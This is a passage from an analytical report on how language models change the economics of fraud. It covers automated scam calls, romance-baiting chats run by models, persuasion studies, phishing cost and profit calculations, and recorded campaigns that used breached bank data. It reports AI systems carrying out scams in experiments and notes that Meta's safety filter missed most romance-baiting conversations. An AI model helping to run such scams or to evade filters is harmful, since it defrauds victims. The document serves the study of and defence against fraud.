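Even an accurate click rate measures only one part of many frauds. A criminal posing as Ellen's bank may have to persuade her over the phone to give him a login code. One selling fake investments may need weeks of friendly messages before she trusts him, and an extortionist needs a threat she will believe. Some of these frauds involve no link, so email experiments miss them entirely. In others, the email only starts a conversation in which most of the persuading happens.

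Such conversations also take up much of a fraudster's time. Models can save that time only if they can keep a conversation going, which researchers have tested by phone and by text.

### Automated scam calls

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, software for *vishing*, or phishing by phone. ViKing transcribes the other person's speech, has GPT-4 Turbo write a reply, and reads it aloud in a synthetic voice.

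The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a sheet of company information, some of it confidential. Each person got three calls without knowing that software was making them. Two were harmless. In the other, the caller posed as an IT specialist, a personnel officer or the head of a partner company, and asked for the secretary's password or Social Security number, or the chief executive's direct number. Of the 240 people, 124 (52%) gave the information. The share fell from group to group as the researchers' warnings got stronger.

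| What the group heard beforehand | Gave the information | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 | $0.50 |
| Also: keep confidential information from unknown callers | 35 of 60 | $0.66 |
| Also: examples of confidential information | 23 of 60 | $1.00 |
| Also: criminals have already tricked this company by phone | 20 of 60 | $1.16 |

The last column divides the average cost of a scam call, 38.5 cents, by each group's success rate. These rates are probably too high for real victims, because the participants were guarding an invented company's secrets and expecting a call, whereas many people ignore calls from unknown numbers. The decline from one group to the next is better evidence than the rates themselves, since everyone played the same role.

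The scam calls lasted 109 seconds on average, so the software cost about $12.70 per hour of talking. Herley's minimum-wage worker costs $7.25 an hour, so at 2024 prices the software was cheaper only if a human caller would have spent more than about two fifths of the shift dialling and waiting. The software's main advantage was that it could make many calls at once, with no need to recruit callers. The synthetic voice accounted for 72% of the cost, so cheaper voices would make the software less expensive relative to human callers.

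Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether a voice agent could complete a scam once the victim cooperated. They connected GPT-4o's voice mode to a web browser and had it attempt five scams, five times each, while a researcher played a victim who believed everything. The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts. The hardest scam was a bank transfer, in which the agent had to log in to a real bank account, ask for the one-time code and move the money. This took 26 steps and about three minutes, and worked once in five attempts.

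The reported average cost was under 75 cents per successful scam, and $2.51 for the bank transfer, but these figures leave out failed attempts. If the four failed transfers each cost as much as the one that worked, the cost per success was about $12.50, which is still small compared with most bank balances. For many of the scams, most failures came from misheard words, which newer models should handle better.

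The two experiments tested persuasion and theft separately, so neither covers a whole fraud, and neither compared the software with human callers. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that a conversation with the voice model shifted people's political opinions 65% as much as a conversation with a human. After learning that the callers were AI, most of Figueiredo's participants said they had recognised this immediately or within a few exchanges.

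Some newer work involves no human participants. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether models will run a marketplace scam that takes payment in advance, with models playing both the scammer and the target. It can show whether a model will go along with the fraud, but not how many people would pay.

ViKing's file on each person held only a name, although all three poses relied on knowing where the person worked, as did the payroll calls at Arizona State. More details would help most when the target tests the caller. When one participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, the bot made one up and the participant ended the call. A criminal with a leaked staff list could have given the real name. A model therefore saves scam callers time, while leaked data is helpful but not essential if the caller has a phone number and a plausible pose.

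### Weeks of friendly messages

In *romance-baiting*, a scammer spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from the Southeast Asian compounds where criminal syndicates run these scams. Most of the 115 low-level scammers among them were victims of human trafficking.

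In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and chatted with them. The other 13% handled management, technology and money laundering, and took over each victim when it was time to ask for large sums. One person typically chats with dozens of targets at once. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the syndicates can profit even after spending hours on each one.

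All 34 insiders the team asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said staff used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies, so a compound could target people whose language its workers did not speak. Some syndicates were testing whether a model could help one worker handle more chats. None of the insiders described software that ran a whole relationship, and they said the main reason was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Syndicates also reserved the final stage for their most skilled staff, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

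The researchers then tested whether a model could do the chatting. For a week, 22 volunteers messaged two partners, each for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were human. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in software that added typing delays, small mistakes and summaries of earlier chats. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the model, compared with 18% for the human.

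The difference is about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, which could explain part of the gap. The human partners were beginners, and an experienced scammer might have done better. The volunteers had agreed to keep chatting, so the software skipped the first few messages, when real targets often lose interest.

The volunteers also gave the model higher scores for trust, but trust may not lead to payment. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charity conversations in which changing a model's style affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. The week-long experiment is reasonable evidence that a model can replace the staff who chat, but much weaker evidence that it can get people to hand over their savings.

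AI companies' safeguards add little to the cost of this stage, because the messages look like friendly chat. Gressel's team ran simulated conversations through Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety filter. It flagged 98% of the tax scams but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and it flagged those for the wrong reasons.

Scammers do not need leaked data for this fraud because the victims provide the facts themselves. One former worker told the researchers that staff had to find out each target's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to continue. Stolen data could reduce some of this screening, especially the Telegram files with "rich" or "investors" in their names, if those labels are accurate.

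### Personal details in persuasive conversation

A scammer who knows these things can also tailor his arguments to the person. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than its unpersonalised messages. Later experiments using debates and political conversations had less clear results.

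In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received demographic facts about the participant. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human opponent.

That comparison mixes the effect of the facts with the effect of the model. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of the facts, and the paper originally reported a significant gain there too. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error. The corrected odds were 49% higher with the facts, but the 95% interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the study can't establish that the personal facts helped.

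Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and measured how far their agreement moved on a 100-point scale. Giving the model information about the person, such as their initial view and their reasons for it, added 0.43 points to this shift on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to persuade. Holding a conversation instead of showing people a 200-word message added about three points.

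Salvi's corrected interval is wide enough to include an effect as small as Hackenburg's, so the two studies conflict less than they first seemed to. The best estimate is that tailoring a political argument to the person helps a little.

This evidence applies only partly to fraud. A model in a political debate uses personal facts to choose arguments. A criminal posing as Ellen's supplier uses her tariff to seem genuine, which none of these experiments tested. The experiments are more relevant to investment scams, where the scammer also has to argue that the investment is a good idea. For these scams, the finding that conversation is more persuasive than a single message probably matters more than the one about personalisation, although investing costs money and changing an opinion in a survey does not.

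*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) comes a little closer to fraud because its participants could give away money. In two experiments with about 650 people each, participants read six short charity appeals and could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the appeals and people wrote the other half. Some appeals suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited a very different kind of person.

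The model's appeals raised slightly more than the human ones in both experiments. Correctly tailored appeals brought in no more than generic ones in the first experiment, but in the second, tailoring increased the average share of the bonus given to an appeal from 11.1% to 13.7%. In both, readers found the model's wrongly tailored appeals less convincing than its generic ones. A criminal using an old or inaccurate file may therefore do worse than one who uses no personal data. People may be much less sensitive to such errors when giving away ten cents of a researcher's money than when giving away their own.

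### Leaked passwords and stolen secrets

Criminals personalised threats with breached data before language models could help them. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) analysed 4.3 million sextortion emails, nearly all from late 2018 and early 2019. The senders falsely claimed to have compromising recordings of the recipient and demanded payment in Bitcoin. In the 15 largest groups of similar emails, about half of the messages quoted a password as proof that the sender had hacked the recipient. The researchers found 51% of a sample of these passwords in at least one of 21 public breaches.

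The criminals received at least $1.3 million in 11 months, but the study does not show how much quoting passwords contributed. Senders did not demand more money when they quoted a password, though they demanded more in English than in most other languages. They also reused Bitcoin addresses across campaigns, so they could not easily have learned which version earned more. Dividing the income by the 4.3 million emails in the sample would be misleading, because spam filters had caught all of them and the payments came from people who received other emails.

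Inserting a password into a standard threat takes almost no effort, so a language model saves the sender very little work. A model could vary the wording to get past filters, but these spammers already did this by swapping words and adding mistakes. A leaked password helps this kind of bluff but isn't essential, since many of the emails didn't include one.

When a criminal really holds someone's secrets, his threat depends on the private data. A model saves him the work of reading it, as Claude did for the extortionist Anthropic investigated and does for the criminals who buy VOLTA.

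This could expose ordinary people to extortion. If reading private messages cost the same cent and a half per person as Czybik's profiles, a criminal could search a million people's messages for something embarrassing for about $15,000. The two cases above are not evidence that criminals do this, since both involved finding the most profitable demand or victim. Most people's messages may contain nothing they would pay to hide, and a criminal who finds something still has to convince the person that paying will keep it secret.

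Extortion also avoids one of the limits on bank fraud, the shortage of money mules. A victim who pays in Bitcoin sends an irreversible payment directly to the criminal, as do many victims of fake cryptocurrency investments. The criminal still has to launder the money, but he doesn't need a new mule for every one or two victims. By reducing the labor of reading stolen data and talking to victims, language models could therefore increase these crimes more than they increase theft from bank accounts.

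## Calculating cost and return per target

Software that writes lures and keeps up conversations helps a criminal only if it brings in more than it costs. Profit per target depends on the message cost, click rate, conversion rate and payoff. Researchers have measured the first two fairly well, but have guessed the other two or taken them from other sources.

### What one message costs

Czybik and colleagues spent three cents per email: about half a cent on web searches and two and a half cents on renting a graphics processor at $2 an hour. Renting ten processors would finish the work ten times faster at the same cost per email. A person needed seven minutes per email, which would cost 85 cents at the minimum wage Herley used, or 28 times as much as the model.

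Heiding and colleagues estimate that each email costs five cents, four for commercial models and one for delivery, assuming that a $1 domain lasts for about 100 emails. The delivery cost is the same whether a person or a model writes the message.

The cost for AI models to reach a given score on tests of maths, science and games has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a hard science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed 30 cents per question to score 75%. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

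If the cost of writing emails fell at the same rate, it would drop from Heiding's four cents to 0.3 cents within a year, and the domain would then account for about three quarters of the total. But nobody has measured the price trend for persuasive emails, and a criminal who rents his own processor saves money only by switching to a smaller model that works equally well.

### Fifty times the profit

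Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. They use a payoff of $136 per victim, an average from security companies. They found no credible figures for how often a click leads to a payment, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. At the lowest industry rate, 0.6% (real estate), a click is worth 82 cents to the criminal. At the median of 2.35% it is worth $3.20, and at the highest rate, 7.9% (food and drink), it is worth $10.74.

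The researchers then subtracted the value of the criminal's time, using either the average US wage of $34.55 an hour or a global average of $2.25. The table shows their results at the middle conversion rate, with a recalculated profit in the last row.

| | Adapted spam | Expert's email | Automated | Automated, checked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of work charged per email | 15 | 30 | 1 | 4.4 |
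| Profit per hour, US wage | −$33.10 | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $7.40 |
| Profit per hour, global wage | −$0.80 | $1.20 | $98.00 | $39.70 |
| Profit per target, global wage, shared texts charged once | $0.36 | $1.72 | $1.63 | $1.57 |

The hourly figures count 15 minutes of work for every copy of the spam email, so a thousand copies would take 250 hours. But a bulk sender writes the text once and sends it to everyone. The figures also count 30 minutes for every copy of the expert's email, although everyone in that group got the same text.

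The last row counts the cost of writing a shared text once, so it is almost nothing per person on a long list. On that basis, the automated emails earn about 4.5 times as much per target as the spam, which is close to the ratio of their click rates, and slightly less than the expert's single email. The figure of 50 does not appear in the paper's table of results. Where both methods make a profit, the automated emails earn 36, 82 or 127 times as much per hour. All of these ratios depend on the labour charge.

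That charge also makes ordinary phishing look unprofitable. Heiding and colleagues cite a simulation by Konradt and colleagues (2016), which similarly found that phishing is generally unprofitable and attracts only highly risk-seeking people. Neither result shows that bulk phishing loses money when one person writes a text and software sends it.

The $16,120 cost of building the software covers 260 hours at a machine-learning engineer's wage of $62 an hour. At the global wage, the attacker recovers this after 2,832 targets at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle rate and 45,860 at the lowest. These figures assume that 54% of targets click, as the volunteers did. If 10.4% clicked, as the warned university staff in Czybik's study did, the attacker would need about 16,000 targets at the highest rate and 66,000 at the middle one, and would never recover the cost at the lowest.

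Even those figures overstate the return on the software, because its owner could have sent everyone a generic email for almost nothing. Only the extra profit from personalising should count towards the development cost. With the like-for-like uplift of 4.5 points and the middle conversion rate, that extra profit is about ten cents per target, so it takes around 155,000 targets to recover $16,120. That is feasible with one large customer file, but not in an attack on a single company. The 260-hour figure may be out of date, though, because a criminal who has a current model write the software would probably need far less time.

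The researchers also applied their cost model to defence. Having a language model screen 1,000 emails costs between $3 and $9. At the lowest conversion rate, screening is worthwhile if at least 0.7% to 2.6% of the emails are phishing, depending on the language model. They cite an estimate that roughly 1% are. The calculation relies on the same $136 payoff, so it is no more certain than the estimate of the attacker's profit.

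### One thousand targets

A more realistic comparison uses the click rates of the university staff with public information, who all had the same warning. The table assumes one email per person, Czybik's writing costs, Heiding's delivery cost of one cent and the middle conversion rate. It values time spent writing by hand at $7.25 an hour.

| Per 1,000 targets | Generic | Model-written | Handwritten |
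|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 59 | 104 | 242 |
| Writing | Almost nothing | $30 | $846 |
| Delivery | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Cost per click | $0.17 | $0.38 | $3.54 |
| Victims who pay | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Revenue | $189 | $332 | $773 |
| Profit before data, later labour and cash-out | $179 | $292 | −$82 |

The generic email has the lowest cost per click, but the model-written one makes more money because its extra 45 clicks cost 67 cents each and are worth $3.20 each. Generic emails return nearly $19 per dollar spent and model-written ones about $8, so the model-written email is the better choice only for a criminal with a limited list of targets.

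Writing the messages by hand loses money at the US minimum wage, but at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour it would make about $500 per 1,000 targets, compared with $292 for the model. Few criminals could hire a writer as skilled as the trial's senior researcher at that wage. Still, the comparison helps explain why the scam compounds in Southeast Asia continued to use trafficked workers after models became available. The model's advantage is greatest on long lists, since writing to 1,000 people takes one person 117 hours and one graphics processor about 12.5 hours.

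The table also suggests that as models get cheaper, criminals will prefer a better model at the old price to the old model at a lower price. Free computing would save at most three cents per target. A model that wrote as well as the researcher would raise the click rate from 10.4% to 24.2%, which is worth 44 cents per target at the middle conversion rate.

### The break-even record price

If delivery costs the same for both kinds of email and nobody has to work on the case after the click, the most a criminal can pay for a record before personalising stops paying is

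break-even record price = uplift × conversion rate × $136 − $0.03

The result depends heavily on which uplift from the trial by Czybik and colleagues is used. The headline rates of 10.0% and 3.9% give an uplift of 6.1 points, and the next two rows use the fairer comparisons. The last row is for a hypothetical model that writes as well as the researcher and still costs three cents.

| Uplift | 0.6% of clickers pay | 2.35% pay | 7.9% pay |
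|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 points (headline) | 2 cents | 16 cents | 63 cents |
| 4.5 points (like for like) | 1 cent | 11 cents | 45 cents |
| 3.6 points (against the survey invitation) | About 0 | 9 cents | 36 cents |
| 18.3 points (as good as handwritten) | 12 cents | 55 cents | $1.94 |

Records sold individually, at 83 cents to $4 each, fail this test in every row based on a measured model. At $1, the record costs 33 times as much as the email. At the middle conversion rate and an uplift of 4.5 points, the average victim would have to lose about $970 to justify that price. A loss that large is plausible for someone a criminal has singled out, but hardly as an average for everyone on an energy supplier's list.

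Buying a whole database is clearly profitable at the middle and highest conversion rates. The National Public Data file, at 0.4 to 0.8 cents per person, would leave the buyer nearly all of the gain. At the lowest rate, even a file that cheap would be borderline. A fresh customer file might cost several cents per person, though this is a guess. It would be profitable at the middle rate but would use up a good part of the 11-cent gain. Whether personalising is profitable therefore depends on the price of data, which depends mainly on how many records the criminal buys at once.

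These limits could be higher because a criminal with rows of customer data saves about 1.3 cents per person on searching and reading pages. He can also use the same row for several frauds and spread its price over them, although people who have just received one suspicious message may be warier of the next.

All these limits assume that a target's tariff or payment date improves a lure as much as the facts on a staff page do, which nobody has measured.

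### From a click to a payment

The conversion rate affects the break-even price more than anything else in the formula, and marketing statistics are a weak source for it. Visitors to an online shop want to buy something, while a person who clicks on a fake bill may become suspicious on the next page, or may already believe the story and be more likely to hand over money than a shopper is. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate could be higher or lower.

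The spam campaign in Herley's worked example is one of the few with a record of each step. In 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and changed links in its spam to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Storm sent adverts for an online pharmacy to nearly 350 million addresses. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, the site received 10,522 visits from real people, and 28 visitors (0.27% of visits) tried to buy something. That rate is less than half of Heiding's lowest.

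Storm also sent messages about an electronic postcard, which asked people to download a free program. Of 6,548 visits to the download site, 541 (8.3%) ended with somebody running the program. The same network's conversion rate was 30 times higher when it asked for something that seemed to cost nothing. The two rates lie on either side of Heiding's range, which at least suggests that the range is wide enough. The Storm researchers strongly warned against using their rates to justify assumptions about other campaigns.

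Phishing pages often ask for a password first. If about one in four people who click enters a password, as in the university tests that Hydari and colleagues analysed, Heiding's middle estimate implies that about one stolen password in ten leads to a payment. The highest estimate implies one in three, and the lowest one in 40. One in three seems too many, given Herley's evidence that thieves fail to get money out of most accounts they can open. For bank fraud, the lower half of the range is probably closer to the truth.

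The $136 payoff has a similar problem. It is an average across several kinds of crime, from stolen logins that prove worthless to ransomware, and a few very large thefts can raise the average well above what a typical victim loses. At the middle conversion rate and an uplift of 4.5 points, personalisation recovers its three-cent cost only if the average payoff is at least $28 per victim. At the lowest conversion rate, the minimum is $111.

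The fraudster's labour after the click reduces the profit further. A click worth $3.20 covers 26 minutes of work at the US minimum wage or 85 minutes at the global average wage. If he spends half an hour on everyone who clicks, he loses money at the US minimum wage, however cheap his emails are. At the global average wage he still makes a profit, but the break-even price of a record falls from 11 cents to about 6, because each additional clicker also takes up his time.

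Software can do some of this work more cheaply. An automated scam call like those that Figueiredo and colleagues tested costs about an eighth of what a click is worth at the middle rate. If the victim cooperates, an automated bank transfer like the one in the experiment by Fang and colleagues would cost about 9% of a $136 payoff, including failed attempts. But a half-hour automated call would cost about $6.35 at 2024 prices, twice the value of the click.

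### When money mules are scarce

So far, the calculation has assumed that the criminal keeps everything he steals. In a bank fraud he has to pay the money mules, and sometimes the people who recruit them. At the middle conversion rate and an uplift of 4.5 points, personalising is no longer profitable if he keeps less than about a fifth of what he steals. There is little research on this step. Heiding and colleagues' model leaves out the cost of laundering, though they mention a simulation by Ding and colleagues (2025), based on 200 real cases, that tests how banks and police can disrupt the laundering of stolen money.

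The shortage of money mules weakens the case for personalising emails more than their fees do. Suppose a criminal has a file of a million customers who click at the same rates as the university staff. At the middle conversion rate, a generic email would produce about 1,400 victims and a model-written one about 2,400. But if he has 100 mules and each can handle two transfers before the bank notices, he can rob only 200 people, far fewer than either email would produce.

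He would then want the cheapest 200 victims, so he would use the generic email. He would have to send it to about 144,000 people, which would cost $1,440, or $7 per victim. The personalised email would go to only 82,000 people but cost $3,270, or $16 per victim. Personalising is worthwhile when he has few targets and plenty of ways to move the money, but it is a waste when he has plenty of targets and few mules.

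Spam filters could reverse this result if they stopped more than about 56% of the generic emails and none of the personal ones. The personal emails would then cost less per victim, unless the criminal used a language model to vary the generic text.

A criminal with few money mules gains more from richer victims than from additional ones. If he can steal $1,000 from each of 200 people instead of $136, his income rises from about $27,000 to $200,000 with the same number of transfers. It is therefore worth sorting stolen data by wealth, as the VOLTA infostealer does, and a criminal who does so can afford to pay $1 or more for a good record. He resembles Herley's targeted attacker, except that a language model does the hour of research.

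### Is targeted phishing now bulk phishing?

The marginal cost of model-written phishing is now close enough to that of bulk phishing to matter for anyone working through a stolen list. A personalised email costs three to five cents, and the model's part of that cost is shrinking. The spam in Herley's example was far cheaper, but it was only worth sending for people who owned the network. According to anecdotal reports, hiring someone to send spam costs a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, the pharmacy campaign would have cost over $25,000 and brought in about $2,700. A sender who pays a cent per message to get past the filters has given up most of the cost advantage of spam.

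For an average person, a personalised lure is more profitable than a generic one if the criminal buys data by the file and more than about one in 200 people who click lose $136. Two of Heiding's three conversion rates are well above that threshold and the lowest is just above it, but the pharmacy spam's 0.27% is below it. At the lowest of Heiding's rates, a single conservative change, such as using the 3.6-point uplift, removes the gain. If each record costs $1, personalising is less profitable than a generic lure even at the highest rate, so ordinary people remain poor targets for criminals who buy data one person at a time.

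Types of fraud differ in how much human time each additional target takes. Software that researches the victim, writes the lure, makes the call and even carries out the bank transfer supports the argument that targeting is now a bulk activity. Extortion and fake cryptocurrency investments also don't depend on a supply of money mules. For these crimes, conversations are almost the only work that still grows with the number of targets, and models are taking them over.

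Theft from bank accounts is still limited by the need to keep recruiting money mules. Better lures may change who the victims are, but they cannot increase the number of successful thefts beyond what the mules can handle. This seems the stronger argument for bank fraud as long as banks can reverse most transfers, but it barely applies to payments that nobody can reverse. If the argument is right, cheap models should have led to faster growth in crimes where victims send the money themselves than in thefts from their accounts.

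## Checking the estimate against recorded crime

If writing a personal message to each person in a stolen file now costs little more than sending them all the same spam, the effects should be visible outside experiments. People should be getting more messages that contain facts about them. Criminals should be using new breaches sooner, because software can read a file faster than people can. Losses should be rising faster than the number of messages, because a larger share of messages succeed. Payments that victims are tricked into making should be growing faster than thefts from their accounts.

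All of this is hard to observe because email companies rarely learn who lost money, and the banks and police who learn about the losses seldom see the messages.

### Who got attacked before language models

*Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) provides a baseline from before criminals had useful language models. The researchers, from Stanford and Google, analysed 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails that Gmail caught between April and August 2020. These emails went to 17 million people in an average week. The researchers compared these people with a sample of other Gmail users, adjusting for age, country, devices and how much they used their accounts. People whose email address had appeared in another company's data breach had 5.2 times the odds of being attacked in a given week.

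The figure varied widely from week to week and was higher in weeks when phishing dominated than when malware did, which suggests that phishers use breached data more than malware gangs do.

The result does not show that the emails contained any personal facts. A leaked file gives a spammer working addresses, and that alone could explain most of the difference. People who appear in breaches have probably registered with more websites, so spammers can find their addresses in other ways. The adjustment for Gmail use would remove only part of that effect.

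About 91% of the phishing campaigns in the study sent fewer than 1,000 emails, although the largest tenth accounted for 76% of all phishing emails. Google's software grouped emails with similar text, and the researchers tracked a group only if it reached at least 50 people in a week. A standard message with Ellen's name inserted would have joined such a group, but a message written from scratch for her might not have matched any other. If Google repeated the study today, a large rise in phishing emails that belong to no group would suggest that criminals no longer send everyone the same text.

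The language of phishing emails would be another useful comparison. In 2020, 79% of phishing emails sent to Japan were in Japanese and 62% of those sent to France were in French, but only 16% of those sent to Spain were in Spanish. Models translate almost for free, so the figure for Spain should have risen by now even if criminals never used personal data.

### How much malicious email models write

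Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security firm Barracuda made the most careful estimate of how much malicious email language models write. They assumed that people wrote practically all emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and used those emails to measure how often three detection programs wrongly labelled human writing as a model's. They then ran the programs on hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had identified as malicious. Using the most precise program, they estimated that models wrote at least 51% of spam in April 2025 and about 14% of *business email compromise*, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money.

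Spam includes a lot of unwanted advertising, so the 51% is not the share of phishing that models write. The detectors also rely on the style of model prose, so they may miss a message that a criminal has edited, or one that a model wrote to sound like a hurried manager.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that the model-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently sent to test which wording got past filters and attracted more clicks. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to remove mistakes and had not changed their strategies. His co-author Cidon, quoted by Cybersecurity Asia, said that people still wrote the vast majority of business email compromise emails, which have to fit the victim's situation more closely, but that AI's share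 was rising steadily.

So criminals adopted models first for the emails that need the least personalisation, which is the reverse of what one would expect if the models were mainly useful for tailoring. This makes commercial sense because spammers benefit from having many versions of a text to get past filters that block copies, while a gang hoping to steal a large sum from a company can afford to have a person write the email. Staff in the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied likewise used ChatGPT to polish and translate text.

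BetaNews' *40 percent of BEC attacks are AI generated* reports that the security firm VIPRE put the AI share of business email compromise at 40% in 2024, nearly three times the university researchers' figure for a later date. VIPRE seems to have included emails that a model wrote only in part, which could explain some of the gap. The difference between the two figures is not evidence that criminals are using AI less.

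Detection programs can't tell whether an email is personal. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* comes closer by having models sort and score 6,000 real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's collection. The models classed 3,937 as spear phishing, but only 8.6% of those scored as personalised, compared with 75% to 92% of the emails that the researchers' own software wrote from social media posts. The models must have defined spear phishing broadly, since most of the emails they put in that class contained little about the recipient.

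The 8.6% figure covers several years of emails, some from before ChatGPT, and people may report convincing personal emails less often than obvious fakes. Still, it suggests that personal lures were uncommon among the phishing emails in the industry's main collection.

Counting distinct texts would not answer the question either. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) uses 3.8 million emails that the same group collected over 13 months. After the researchers removed exact duplicates and emails without a body, 76% remained. But phishers routinely add invisible text to their emails to confuse filters, so two emails can differ without either containing a fact about its recipient.

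However, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, reports that EvilTokens, a group that sells phishing tools to other criminals, increased its AI-enabled attacks by 1,380% in 2026 and used AI to personalise them to an unprecedented degree. That growth may have started from a very small number, so it does not show how common such attacks are. But the report is more recent than the Columbia estimate, which is more than a year and a half old, and models have become much cheaper and better since.

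### French bank details in fake bills

The clearest case of criminals using breached data on ordinary people involves no known AI. In October 2024, an intruder broke into the systems of the French internet provider Free and its mobile arm and accessed data on 24 million subscriber contracts, according to *Data breach* (2026), a notice from CNIL, France's data protection regulator. For customers of both companies, the data included the IBAN, the number that identifies a European bank account.

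In *Oh non! Spear phishing campaign targets users in France*, an analysis for IBM, Onut, Cassagne and Jourdan say the data sold for about $175,000. They put the number of people affected at about 20 million, which makes the price just under a cent per person, close to the wholesale prices of other large files.

Five months after the theft, people in France began getting emails saying their Amazon Prime subscription would renew at €480 a year. The emails quoted the recipient's name, address and IBAN. A button to cancel the subscription led to a copy of Amazon's login page, and some versions also asked for card details. By 25 April 2025, the IBM team had found 17 waves of the campaign on one server and counted more than 160,000 people who had clicked in about a month.

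The team does not report how many emails the criminals sent, but the leak limits how many people they could have targeted. IBM counted the IBANs of five million people in it, so if each click came from a different person, at least 3.2% of recipients clicked. The rate could be much higher if the criminals emailed only some of those five million.

At the middle conversion rate from the profit formula, 160,000 clicks would be worth about $510,000, nearly three times what the file cost. At the lowest rate, they would be worth about $130,000, less than the file cost, although the campaign continued for several more weeks.

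The same trick was still in use in the summer of 2026. *Cellcast* (Delacroix, 2026) reports that from 1 August, thousands of people in France got emails about a subscription to a service called Cellcast. The emails showed their real personal and bank details, which Delacroix traces to the Free breach and a 2025 breach at the telecoms company Bouygues. *Un an après une énorme cyberattaque, des abonnés Bouygues visés* (Musset, 2026) describes a similar email about a €69.90 subscription to a service called Classplus. It gave the customer's name and real IBAN, and had a button to dispute the charge within seven days.

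These emails show that criminals do not have to use stolen data quickly. People rarely change their bank account, so the Free file was still useful nearly two years after the theft. The criminals also did not need to pose as the company that lost the data, because the IBAN made a charge from any company look real. The experiments had not tested this use of stolen data. The campaigns cannot show how much the IBAN helped, because nobody sent a comparable group the same email without it.

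### Two breaches in the news

The digital bank Revolut confirmed on 12 September 2026 that it had given customer data to an impostor. Two days later, a customer received a text message in the same conversation as the bank's genuine ones. The message said their account would be restricted unless they confirmed their identity through a link (Muncaster, 2026, *Revolut Customers Targeted with New Wave of Phishing Attacks*). Another customer described a page that imitated Revolut's video identity check and then asked for a password.

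The stolen data could have supported very persuasive lures. Arntz (2026), in *Revolutのデータ漏洩から数日後にフィッシングメールが出現*, says it included dates of birth, addresses, phone numbers, copies of passports, verification selfies and account statements. But the texts, as he describes them, quoted none of it. Arntz works for Malwarebytes, the security company that found the messages, and says it is unclear whether the senders had the stolen data or were unrelated fraudsters exploiting the news.

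The second explanation seems at least as likely. Muncaster reports that only several hundred accounts were affected, while anyone can send a text about Revolut to a list of phone numbers. IntelFusions' *Revolut customers phished two days after breach news* (2026) points out that customers expect to hear from a company after it announces a breach, and that criminals take advantage of this. The two-day delay may therefore reflect how quickly fraudsters react to news of a breach. It is also counted from the announcement, and the thieves said they had had access for about six months to the email accounts they used to deceive the bank.

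The theft itself looks like the work of Herley's targeted attacker, because the thieves seem to have chosen rich victims before they had the data. They reportedly used public blockchain records to find wealthy cryptocurrency owners, then posed as Italian police and asked Revolut for those people's files.

On 30 September 2026, nearly two years after the breach, Free Mobile customers received a phishing email that imitated the company's own. *Convincing Free Mobile phishing emails appear after data breach* (Boursier, 2026) describes an email that claimed a €9.99 invoice was unpaid, threatened to suspend the customer's service, and linked to a page asking for card details. Boursier, who also works for Malwarebytes, had seen many badly written scams aimed at these customers since the breach and found this one unusually well made. A model could have improved the writing, but the sender had also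 copied the company's logo and email template, which requires no model. Boursier reports no leaked details in the message and no sign of AI.

| Campaign | Delay | Leaked facts in the message | AI use shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime emails, 2025 (Onut and colleagues) | Five months after the theft | Name, address, IBAN | None |
| Classplus emails, August 2026 (Musset) | About a year after the theft | Name, IBAN | None |
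| Revolut texts, September 2026 (Arntz) | Two days after the announcement | None | None |
| Free Mobile invoice, September 2026 (Boursier) | Nearly two years after the theft | None | None |

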